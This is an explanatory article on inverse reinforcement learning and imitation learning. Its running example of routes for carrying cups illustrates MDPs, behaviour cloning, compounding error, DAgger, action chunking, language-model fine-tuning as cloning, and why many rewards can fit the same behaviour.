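# Inferring Human Goals from Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning

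## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. The name comes from reversing the older problem of reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies a numerical score, the reward, and a computer system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the actions and infers the reward. Imitation learning is the wider practice of training a system on examples of someone else's behaviour, whether or not the system works out the reward.

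Both fields start from the observation that people often find a task easier to do than to score. Chess is simple to score, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Driving is harder, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose it as their example because a driver balances many wishes at once and would struggle to write down how much each one counts. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 whenever the car brings its speed closer to that of the car it must follow, and −1 whenever the difference grows. That reward covers speed but leaves out the gap to the car in front and the room left for the car behind. Each repair adds another quantity that the designer must weigh against the rest, whereas recordings of real drivers merging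 already exist.

Economists had long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied it to a sequence of decisions by Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, who had to decide when to replace each engine. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman posed a similar inverse problem for a simple class of systems in 1964. In machine learning, the question dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with two algorithms for a learner that knows the agent's whole pattern of behaviour and a third for a learner that has only a finite set of recordings. They wanted to explain how people and animals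 behave and to build machines that learn a skill from an expert. Russell later proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values, which interested Owain Evans and other researchers concerned with AI safety.

### A task as states, actions and rewards

Suppose a person carries cups from a kitchen to a meeting room several times a day. Route A takes 2 minutes and crosses one wet patch of floor. Route B takes 3 minutes and route C takes 5, and both are dry. An AI system watches ten trips.

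| Route | Minutes | Wet patches | Trips out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The person is the demonstrator and the AI system is the learner. Most of the literature describes such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The first three are a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. In the cup example, the only state that calls for a decision is standing in the kitchen with the cups, the actions are the three routes, and every route leads to the meeting room for certain. A fuller model would give route A some chance of leading to a state in which the person has slipped and the cups are on the floor. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and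 action.

The fourth part is the reward function R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. Researchers commonly build it from features, which are measurable properties of the state and action, each with a weight:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, and each w measures how much the demonstrator cares about it, with a negative weight for things the demonstrator would rather avoid. The cups example needs only two features, minutes spent and wet patches crossed, but real applications use more. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

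Suppose the weights are −1 for each minute and −2 for each wet patch. Route A then scores −2 − 2 = −4, route B scores −3 and route C scores −5, so a person with this reward would like B best and C least. These weights are invented, and the learner has to work out which weights the person in the kitchen actually has.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, completes the MDP. It sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one. If an agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total that it tries to make large is

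r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 have a discounted sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. In the cup example, each trip counts as one decision with one reward, so discounting has no effect.

A policy π is a rule that gives the action to take in each state or, if the agent's behaviour varies, the probability π(a|s) of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if the agent follows the best possible policy after taking action a. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in each state. In the cups example, nothing follows the choice of route, so Q* for each route is its reward.

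A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The learner has ten very short ones, which are only a sample from the person's policy. In this sample, 20% of the trips are A, 70% are B and 10% are C. The learner can also compute the average amount of each feature per trip. The ten trips take 2×2 + 7×3 + 1×5 = 30 minutes and cross two wet patches, so the averages are 3.0 minutes and 0.2 wet patches. These averages matter because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its expected features. Under the invented weights, the person's average score is −1×3.0 − 2×0.2 = −3.4 a trip, the same as averaging the ten trips' scores directly.

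### Copying the policy or recovering the reward

The learner can now estimate the policy, so that it takes B about seven times in ten when it carries cups itself. Or it can look for the weights and plan its own route with the reward it finds. In this second task, the learner has the demonstrations and every part of the MDP except the reward, and must find the reward that best explains the demonstrations. In the classical version, it knows the transition probabilities in advance.

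The two approaches may lead to much the same behaviour until something in the building changes. Suppose the floor on route A dries. A system that copied the policy has never seen the person choose between a dry A and a dry B, so if it simply repeats what it saw, it keeps taking B, the longer route. A system that inferred the person's dislike of extra minutes and wet patches can work out the new scores. With the invented weights, A now scores −2 and B scores −3, so the system switches to A. If someone locks the door on route B, a rule for taking B is useless, but the weights still rank A above C.

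Arora and Doshi follow Russell in calling the reward inherently more transferable than the policy. Even a small change in the environment, such as in how unpredictable the effects of actions are, can make a learned policy unusable, with no obvious way to revise it. The agent's preferences may not have changed, though. If the new environment contains situations that the old one lacked, the learner may only have to extend the reward to them.

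Economists value the same property. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Because the tax had varied so little, a statistical summary of past car purchases could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used Danish car owners' choices under the existing tax to estimate what they want, then computed what the same people would choose under different taxes. They predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

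A learned reward should be most useful in a new environment, but it isn't guaranteed to work there. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, under the standard assumptions, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. They also show that if the environment changes, a reward that explained the old behaviour perfectly may lead to the wrong behaviour.

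How much that matters depends on what the reward is for. When IRL is used for imitation, according to Skalse and Abate, it does not matter whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's true ones, as long as they help the machine act well. The true preferences are important when the machine is meant to serve the person in the kitchen. If the machine's inferred reward penalises the wet floor, when the person actually likes the view along route B, the machine may carry cups acceptably for months and then choose badly once a dry route without a view becomes available.

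### From wants to actions

A learner that only copies people needs no theory of why they act. It can learn to predict the action a person takes in each state. Rawat and Rust point out that this does not require assuming that the actions were good.

Recovering a reward does require a theory of how a person's reward gives rise to their actions, which researchers call a behavioural model. If the person weighed up the routes carefully before each of the two trips along route A, the wet patch cannot bother them very much. If they were thinking about something else and turned the wrong way, it may bother them a great deal. The ten recorded trips are identical in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the behavioural model. Every method of inferring a reward contains one, whether or not its designers state it.

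Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume one of three simple models of this relationship, which leave out people's systematic mistakes.

Under **optimal choice**, the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* made this assumption. It is the easiest to work with, but it is strict, because an optimal agent may vary its behaviour only among actions that are exactly tied. If the person in the kitchen is optimal, the three routes must be equally good, because the person took each of them at least once. That is hard to believe of someone who took one route seven times in ten, yet under this assumption a single careless trip by another route is enough to imply that it is just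 as good.

**Boltzmann-rational choice.** The demonstrator takes better actions more often, but any action can occur. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), or in full

P(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The formula depends only on differences in Q*: an action that is worse by 1 is less likely by a factor of exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1. With the invented weights and β = 1, the person would take A on 24% of trips, B on 67% and C on 9%. With β = 3 the person would take B on 95% of trips. At β = 0 all three routes are equally likely whatever the person wants, and as β grows without limit the model turns into optimal choice. Under this model the odd trip along C is unsurprising, and the learner need not conclude that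 C is as good as B.

**Maximum entropy.** Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. In the maximum causal entropy model the demonstrator behaves as if each step brought the ordinary reward plus a bonus for entropy,

R(s, a) + αH(π(s))

where H is the entropy of the choice made in state s and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that earns the largest discounted total again has the exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but with a "soft" Q in place of Q*. The soft Q credits an action with the range of reasonable options that it leaves open later, as well as with the best of them. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of a person with limited powers of planning. Such a traveller may take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because the faster route goes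 badly wrong if one connection fails.

For a single choice, such as the cups, the last two models give identical probabilities. They differ when one decision leads to another. Suppose a corridor forks, with one door at the end of the left branch, two at the end of the right, and a reward of 1 behind every door. With β and α equal to 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person sees a best value of 1 on either side and goes left half the time, so the left-hand door gets half of all visits and each right-hand door gets a quarter. In the maximum entropy model, the left branch has a value of 1 and the right branch has a value of log(e + e), about 1.69. The person therefore turns right two times in three, and each door gets a third of the visits.

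Which of these is closer to how people behave is open to argument. Rawat and Rust criticise the Boltzmann model for favouring paths with fewer branches even when the total rewards are equal. But as economists, they also see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. They prefer to read the same exponential formula as describing a person who always picks the best option, but for reasons that the observer can only partly see. On that reading, it makes sense for the right branch of the corridor to get extra visitors, because its two doors give two chances that one of them suits the person that day. The two trips along route A also need not have been mistakes, since the person may have been late for the meeting.

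## Copying what a person does

Copying is the natural first choice when a machine has to learn a task from a person, because it does not require a theory of why the person acts. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, also does not require knowing how actions change the world. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour cloning is the first baseline for any project that learns from a fixed set of recordings.

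Copying can be enough when the machine will work in the same conditions as the person did and does not need to do better. It would suit a robot that moves the same kind of bottle into the same box all day. The robot's success depends largely on what happens after it makes a small mistake, and much of the research on imitation concerns that problem.

### Behaviour cloning step by step

Each data point pairs a state with the action the person took in it. A one-minute recording at 30 readings a second yields 1,800 pairs. The ten cup trips, with one decision each, yield only ten.

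Next comes the loss, a number that measures how badly a policy π predicts the recorded actions. The usual choice is the logarithmic loss,

L(π) = −Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. For the cups, the sum has two terms for route A, seven for route B and one for route C. It is smallest when the policy takes the routes in the person's own proportions, 20%, 70% and 10%, which gives a loss of 8.02. A policy that takes each route a third of the time has a loss of 10.99. A policy that always takes B has an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to three trips that happened. If the designer counted wrong guesses instead, always taking B would win, with three wrong in ten against an average of 4.6 for the policy that mixes the routes as the person does. So the choice of loss already decides whether the copy keeps the person's rarer actions.

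Ten trips are also very little data. Two A trips in ten would not be surprising from a person who takes route A anywhere from about 3% to 56% of the time in the long run.

Real tasks have far too many states to count in this way, so the policy is usually a neural network, and training gradually adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on camera images from simulated robot tasks, with 50 successful human demonstrations for each task. On several tasks, two policies predicted the person's actions about equally well on recordings held back from training, but completed the task at very different rates. A low loss on held-back recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy will complete the task.

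At deployment, the machine observes the state, draws an action from the policy, carries it out and observes the next state. Its own actions now determine which states it meets, whereas during training every state came from the person's behaviour.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the machine has to steer as it carries the cups, and a trip along the corridor takes 100 small steps. The person always walked down the middle. If the machine steers slightly wrong once, it ends up closer to the wall than the person ever was, and no recording shows how to get back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) use the term "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the training states and the states the machine meets in use. The resulting growth in mistakes is called compounding error.

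Dean Pomerleau ran into the problem in the 1980s, when he trained a neural network to drive a van by imitating a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the path, so the network had no examples of how to return to it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found the same problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program, which always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data. More demonstrations did not help, because they still contained no examples of getting free.

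The classical bound puts a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the copy's average error rate in the states that the demonstrator visits. Over one run, the chance that the copy ever leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. If it does leave, it can lose at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

T × Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy makes an error on at most one run in ten, and the bound is 10. If errors are equally likely at every step and the copy never recovers from the first one, it loses about 4.9 steps per run on average. The average reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that the copy goes wrong there on one run in ten and loses all 100 steps of that run. Such problems exist, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

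Now suppose the learner has trained on states it reaches itself, with the person supplying the right action in each, and that its error rate in those states is ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over afterwards. The expected extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 0.1 when u = 1.

| Bound, with ε = 0.001 | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, T²ε | 10 | 40 |
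| Learner corrected in its own states, u = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Learner corrected in its own states, u = 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This comparison overstates the benefit of correction a little, because the two error rates refer to different states, and 0.001 may be harder to reach in the unusual states a learner wanders into. Correction also doesn't improve the worst-case bound when a single mistake cannot be repaired. If the machine drops the cups on the first step, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

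### Letting the person correct the learner

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the person doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the person which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
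5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the corridor example, the second round would include positions near the wall, each paired with the person's instruction to steer back. The theorem's bound for the policy DAgger returns is uTε plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, since the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger collected about 1,000 data points per round, and its kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With an earlier correction method, the kart still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds. DAgger's advantage was much smaller in reading handwritten words, where a mistake only gives the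 program one wrong letter as a clue to the next. There it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger's weakness is that a person must label every state the learner visits, including many that a competent learner would never reach, which is a lot of work. Labelling while the learner steers is also awkward. People respond late and then overcorrect because they cannot feel the effect of their actions.

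In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) let the person decide when to step in. The person watches a car drive, takes over when it starts to go wrong, brings it back to safety and returns control. While the person leaves the car alone, the method treats the car's actions as good enough. A takeover marks the states just before it as bad, and the recovery provides a near-optimal path back to a good state. The learner turns these signals into constraints on its estimate of how good each action is, then updates the estimate and drives again. On a real and a simulated driving task, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human control, or about one minute, not counting the time and effort the person spent watching.

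Other designs have the robot ask for help, so that a person needs to watch it less. Zare and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which requests a takeover only when the situation is sufficiently unfamiliar or risky, and stays within a preset limit on interruptions. Another approach needs no person on call. The learner practises on its own and is rewarded for returning to the demonstrated states. In one such method, every step recorded in the demonstrations gets a reward of 1 and every other step gets 0. Adversarial imitation, covered later with the large-scale methods, learns the reward instead of fixing it.

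### When errors compound and when they don't

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given. It leaves open how many recordings a learner needs to reach that rate, and whether longer recordings help it more. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, answered both questions for cloning with the logarithmic loss. Instead of adding up errors step by step, they measured how far the copy's whole trajectories depart from the demonstrator's. Suppose there are n recordings and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the copy's expected shortfall in reward is at most about

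R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can bring. The number of steps has disappeared. For a task that pays 1 for success at the end, the older analysis gave T log|Π| / n, which is a hundred times as much when T = 100. If every step can pay up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, where the older analysis had T².

The old inequality still holds for any given ε, but it no longer follows that cloning must need disproportionately more data as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method of correction can beat cloning when both have the same number of annotated trajectories. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse as the tasks grew longer.

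Those results depend on conditions that a person may not meet. The policy has to share parameters across the steps of the task. If each step can have its own rule, the quadratic growth returns, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid it in general, even one that can question the demonstrator. Quadratic growth can also return if the demonstrator varies their choices at random, as the person with the cups seems to, although Foster and colleagues show that this does not happen when mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

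The case for correction also looks stronger when the person's effort is counted state by state. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, compared the guarantees on that basis for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. Correction has the better guarantee when a correcting label takes well under R/u times as much effort as a recorded action, where R is the most a run can earn and u is the most one mistake can lose. If R is 100 and u is 5, that ratio is 20. On several of their 1,000-step simulated control tasks, the corrected learner matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

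Copying is also difficult for robots because a joint angle or a steering angle can take any value in a range. A copy can match a person's choice of route exactly, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system settles down by itself after a nudge. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using its recordings. Steering that keeps one system steady throws the other off course, so any simple policy that copies the demonstrator closely must destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every learned policy.

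This result also applies to IRL when the learner has only the recordings and cannot try out actions itself. In that case, inferring a reward does not protect against drift.

There are ways round the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robotics laboratories already used. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before taking a new observation. They proved that this prevents exponential growth in error if the system is stable when left alone. The second, for systems that are not, is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the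 data include small departures from the path and the recoveries from them. This is much easier to organise than DAgger because the person does not have to correct the learner afterwards.

Chunking works well in practice, but researchers still disagree about why. On a set of 90 simulated household tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured average success of 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time and 89.2% for policies that used chunks. Policies that chose one action at a time based on camera images from several steps earlier reached 94.0%. So on these tasks at least, most of the benefit came from relying on older observations, which are less likely to show the effects of the robot's own recent errors. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, success rates were 28.0% for single actions, 51.6% for single actions based on older images and 75.2% for chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute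 the remaining advantage of chunks to the way a chunking policy learns to predict the same action from many different moments, which makes it act like an ensemble of predictors.

When opening a drawer, the demonstrators also paused for several steps once they reached the handle, perhaps to check their grip. A policy that considers only the present state cannot reproduce this habit. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the policy can learn only a probability of waiting and a probability of moving.

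Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability condition by injecting small errors into twelve manipulation tasks and measuring whether they grew or shrank. States in which the errors clearly shrank were rare, so stability can't fully explain why chunking succeeds. The failure rate of single-step cloning also varies widely. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), which covered 51 manipulation tasks, single-step cloning succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the best of five improved single-step methods reached 9.8%.

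### Robots that learned from demonstrations

With chunking and large networks, robots can now learn some tasks from about a hundred demonstrations. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator guided a humanoid robot by remote control through 100 attempts to pick up a bottle and put it in a box. The 96 successful attempts became the training data. A chunking policy trained only for this task succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. GR00T N1.7, a general robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction as input, succeeded in 19 of 20 after training on the same recordings. Twenty trials are too few to rank the two, but both can clearly do the task in the setting where they learned it.

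Results are worse on harder tasks. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five general models on 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, recorded on the same robots and at the same sites as the tests. GR00T N1.7 did best on a cheap single arm, while π0.5 did best on a research arm and a two-armed robot. No model completed any of the five humanoid tasks, and their average progress through those tasks ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Whether 100 demonstrations are enough therefore depends on the task and the robot.

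Some developers now treat demonstrations as a starting point. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Robots then practised particular tasks while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. From the marks, a second network learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, and its estimates showed which actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of completed jobs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The paper's reason for going beyond imitation is that a copy can at best be as good as its demonstrations. The marks are a reward in the sense that they give the robot a goal other than resembling the demonstrations.

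Even the bottle experiment used a little of this kind of information, because someone had to know the task's goal to discard the four failed attempts.

### Language models as imitators

Supervised fine-tuning, a common step in turning a language model into an assistant, is behaviour cloning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, often written by people, and trains the model to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Training minimises the logarithmic loss defined above. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) set out this equivalence formally in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The equivalence also covers the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text from the internet.

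A language model writing an answer continues from its own earlier tokens, so it can drift just as a robot does. But because tokens come from a fixed list, its errors avoid the exponential growth that affects continuous actions. If the model can represent the writer's behaviour exactly, Foster and colleagues' result applies, and long answers need not be worse than short ones. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which the model cannot do this. They proved that, for any training method that adds up a loss token by token, the gap between the trained model and the best one available can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Other methods can avoid this in principle, but the one they give is impractical to compute.

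Developers have also adopted DAgger's remedy in on-policy distillation, where a smaller model writes text and a stronger one supplies the probabilities it would have given to the next tokens. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, found that the common versions can settle on a poor policy. This can happen when the poor policy often reaches a state in which a good policy would do badly, though the good policy almost never goes there. Comparing the two on the poor policy's text then makes the good policy look worse. Their solution gives less weight to states that a candidate policy would rarely reach. They also prove that text written by the stronger model can be just as useful for training, so here too interaction is not always necessary.

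### What a copy reveals about goals

The clone in the kitchen takes the wet route on 20% of its trips, whatever the person's reason was. If the person took it because they were late, the clone will sometimes cross the wet floor when there is no hurry. If the two trips were mistakes, the clone will repeat them at the same rate. Recording more of the person's trips would give a more precise estimate of the rate, but wouldn't show why the person took the wet route.

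If the data included the time left before each meeting, the clone could learn to take A when the person is late and B otherwise. This would make it a better copy and give a useful hint about the person's reasons. But recording more variables also gives the learner more ways to make mistakes.

Suppose the person switches on the light in corridor A just before taking it, and the camera records the light as part of the state. In the data, the light is on exactly when the person takes A, so a clone can predict every choice from the light and ignore the clock. When the machine carries the cups alone, nobody touches the switch, so it never takes A, however late it is. Zare and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. The policy relies on something that accompanies the action instead of what causes it. Held-back recordings would not reveal the mistake,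 because the light predicts the route in those as well.

Such false cues are common when actions leave traces in later observations. In one version, the copycat problem, the demonstrator's actions change slowly, so the policy learns to repeat the previous action, which is nearly always right. It then fails at the few moments when the person did something new. This complicates the drawer example, where a policy would need a record of past steps to reproduce the pause. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly in practice, although they attribute this to the amount of data such policies need.

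One remedy is to train the network to discard information about previous actions while keeping whatever else helps predict the next one. Another is to intervene, by asking the demonstrator or acting in the environment, to find out which cues matter. In the kitchen, the machine could set off along B when it is late and the light is off, and the person could tell it to take A. After a few such corrections, the light would no longer reliably predict the route. The clone could then predict when this person takes A, but not how many extra minutes they would walk to avoid a wet floor.

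## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

How many extra minutes a person would walk to avoid a wet floor depends on their reward, so a learner has to infer the reward to find out. Scarce data and human error make this harder. But even if the person with the cups always made the best choice, and the learner had watched unlimited trips and knew exactly how every action changes the world, many rewards would still fit the person's behaviour.

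The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is zero for every state and action. All policies then have the same value, so all of them are optimal, including always taking B, always taking C and leaving the cups in the kitchen. A reward of 7 everywhere has the same effect. Such rewards are called degenerate, and a machine that adopted one would have no reason to carry the cups.

### The condition a reward must meet

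Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. In the form given by Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it requires that

(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every action a that the demonstrator did not choose there. R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator acts as observed, and its row P₁(i) gives the chance of each next state from state i. Pₐ(i) is the corresponding row for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is shorthand for

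R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …

This is the reward now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on, which is the value of each state if the demonstrator keeps acting as observed. The condition requires the observed action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

To apply it to the cups, we treat each route as a state, with the invented rewards of −4 for A, −3 for B and −5 for C, and give the kitchen and the meeting room zero. The trip ends in the meeting room, so the value of each route is its own reward. For someone who always takes B, comparing B with A gives −3 − (−4) = 1, and comparing it with C gives −3 − (−5) = 2. Neither is negative, so the reward passes. The all-zero reward gives 0 both times and also passes.

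Each inequality rules out half the space of possible rewards, along a boundary that runs through the all-zero reward. Sometimes only the constant rewards remain, such as 0 everywhere or 7 everywhere, and no other reward can explain the behaviour. Sometimes every remaining reward makes some alternative tie with the observed action. In all other cases, infinitely many rewards make the observed policy strictly the best, even when rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one. Komanduru and Honorio proved that in these cases, with enough data on how actions change the world, their algorithm will very probably find a reward that makes the policy optimal, though infinitely many others would too.

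### What always taking B reveals

Let t be the penalty for a minute and p the penalty for a wet patch. The total penalty is then 2t + p for route A, 3t for route B and 5t for route C. B has a lower penalty than C only if t is above zero, and a lower penalty than A only if p is greater than t. If the person strictly prefers B, the learner can therefore conclude only that time carries some penalty and that a wet patch carries a larger penalty than one minute. The two rewards below, with penalties in minutes, show this.

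| Cost of a wet patch | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice if someone locks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3 | 5 | A |
| 100 | 102 | 3 | 5 | C |

Both rewards predict B on every trip, so observing another thousand trips would not help us choose between them. They differ on which route is second-best, and someone who always chooses the best route never has to reveal that.

Even the modest conclusion about the wet patch depends on the learner having the right features. If the view along route B is worth 1.5 minutes to the person, B is as good to them as a 1.5-minute route without the view. They would therefore choose B over A, which takes 2 minutes, even if they didn't mind wet floors.

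### Rescaling and potential shaping

Some changes to a reward, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never affect which choice is optimal. A person who chooses optimally acts the same whether a minute and a wet patch have rewards of −10 and −20 or −1 and −2. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling every reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities, so the learner can find the scale of the rewards only if it already knows β.

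Another change, potential shaping, is harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP with the same discount factor.

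We can check this on the cups by splitting routes A and B into two legs each and setting γ = 0.9. The wet patch is on the second leg of A, and B passes a landing after one minute. The kitchen has a potential of 4, the landing has 20, and everywhere else has zero.

| Leg | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, kitchen to corridor | −1 | −1 + 0 − 4 = −5 |
| A, corridor to meeting room | −3 | −3 |
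| B, kitchen to landing | −1 | −1 + 0.9×20 − 4 = 13 |
| B, landing to meeting room | −2 | −2 + 0 − 20 = −22 |

Under the original reward, A's discounted total is −1 + 0.9×(−3) = −3.7 and B's is −2.8. Under the shaped reward, the totals are −7.7 and −6.8. Shaping lowers both by 4, the potential of the kitchen, so B is still ahead by 0.9. Taken at face value, the shaped reward describes someone who loves arriving at the landing and hates leaving it. On these trips, that person would make the same choices as someone who dislikes only wet patches and time spent travelling.

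### What a less predictable person reveals

A learner can infer more from a person who sometimes takes the other routes than from one who always takes the best route. Suppose the person follows the maximum entropy model, also called entropy-regularised choice, with α = 1, and that their true long-run rates for A, B and C are 20%, 70% and 10%. B's reward then exceeds A's by log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, and C's by log(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, so the learner knows that A is the second-best route. The learner still can't determine a constant added to all three rewards, but this constant has no effect on the choice. These inferences depend on the variation in the person's choices actually following the model.

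In tasks with several decisions, more remains open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards consistent with an entropy-regularised policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v can assign any number to each state, and whatever numbers the learner picks turn out to be the values of the states under the resulting reward. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state.

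A better algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two rewards produce the same policy, they also produce recordings with the same statistics, so the data cannot distinguish between them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to tasks with infinitely many states and actions, where the reward can also take any value in situations that never arise.

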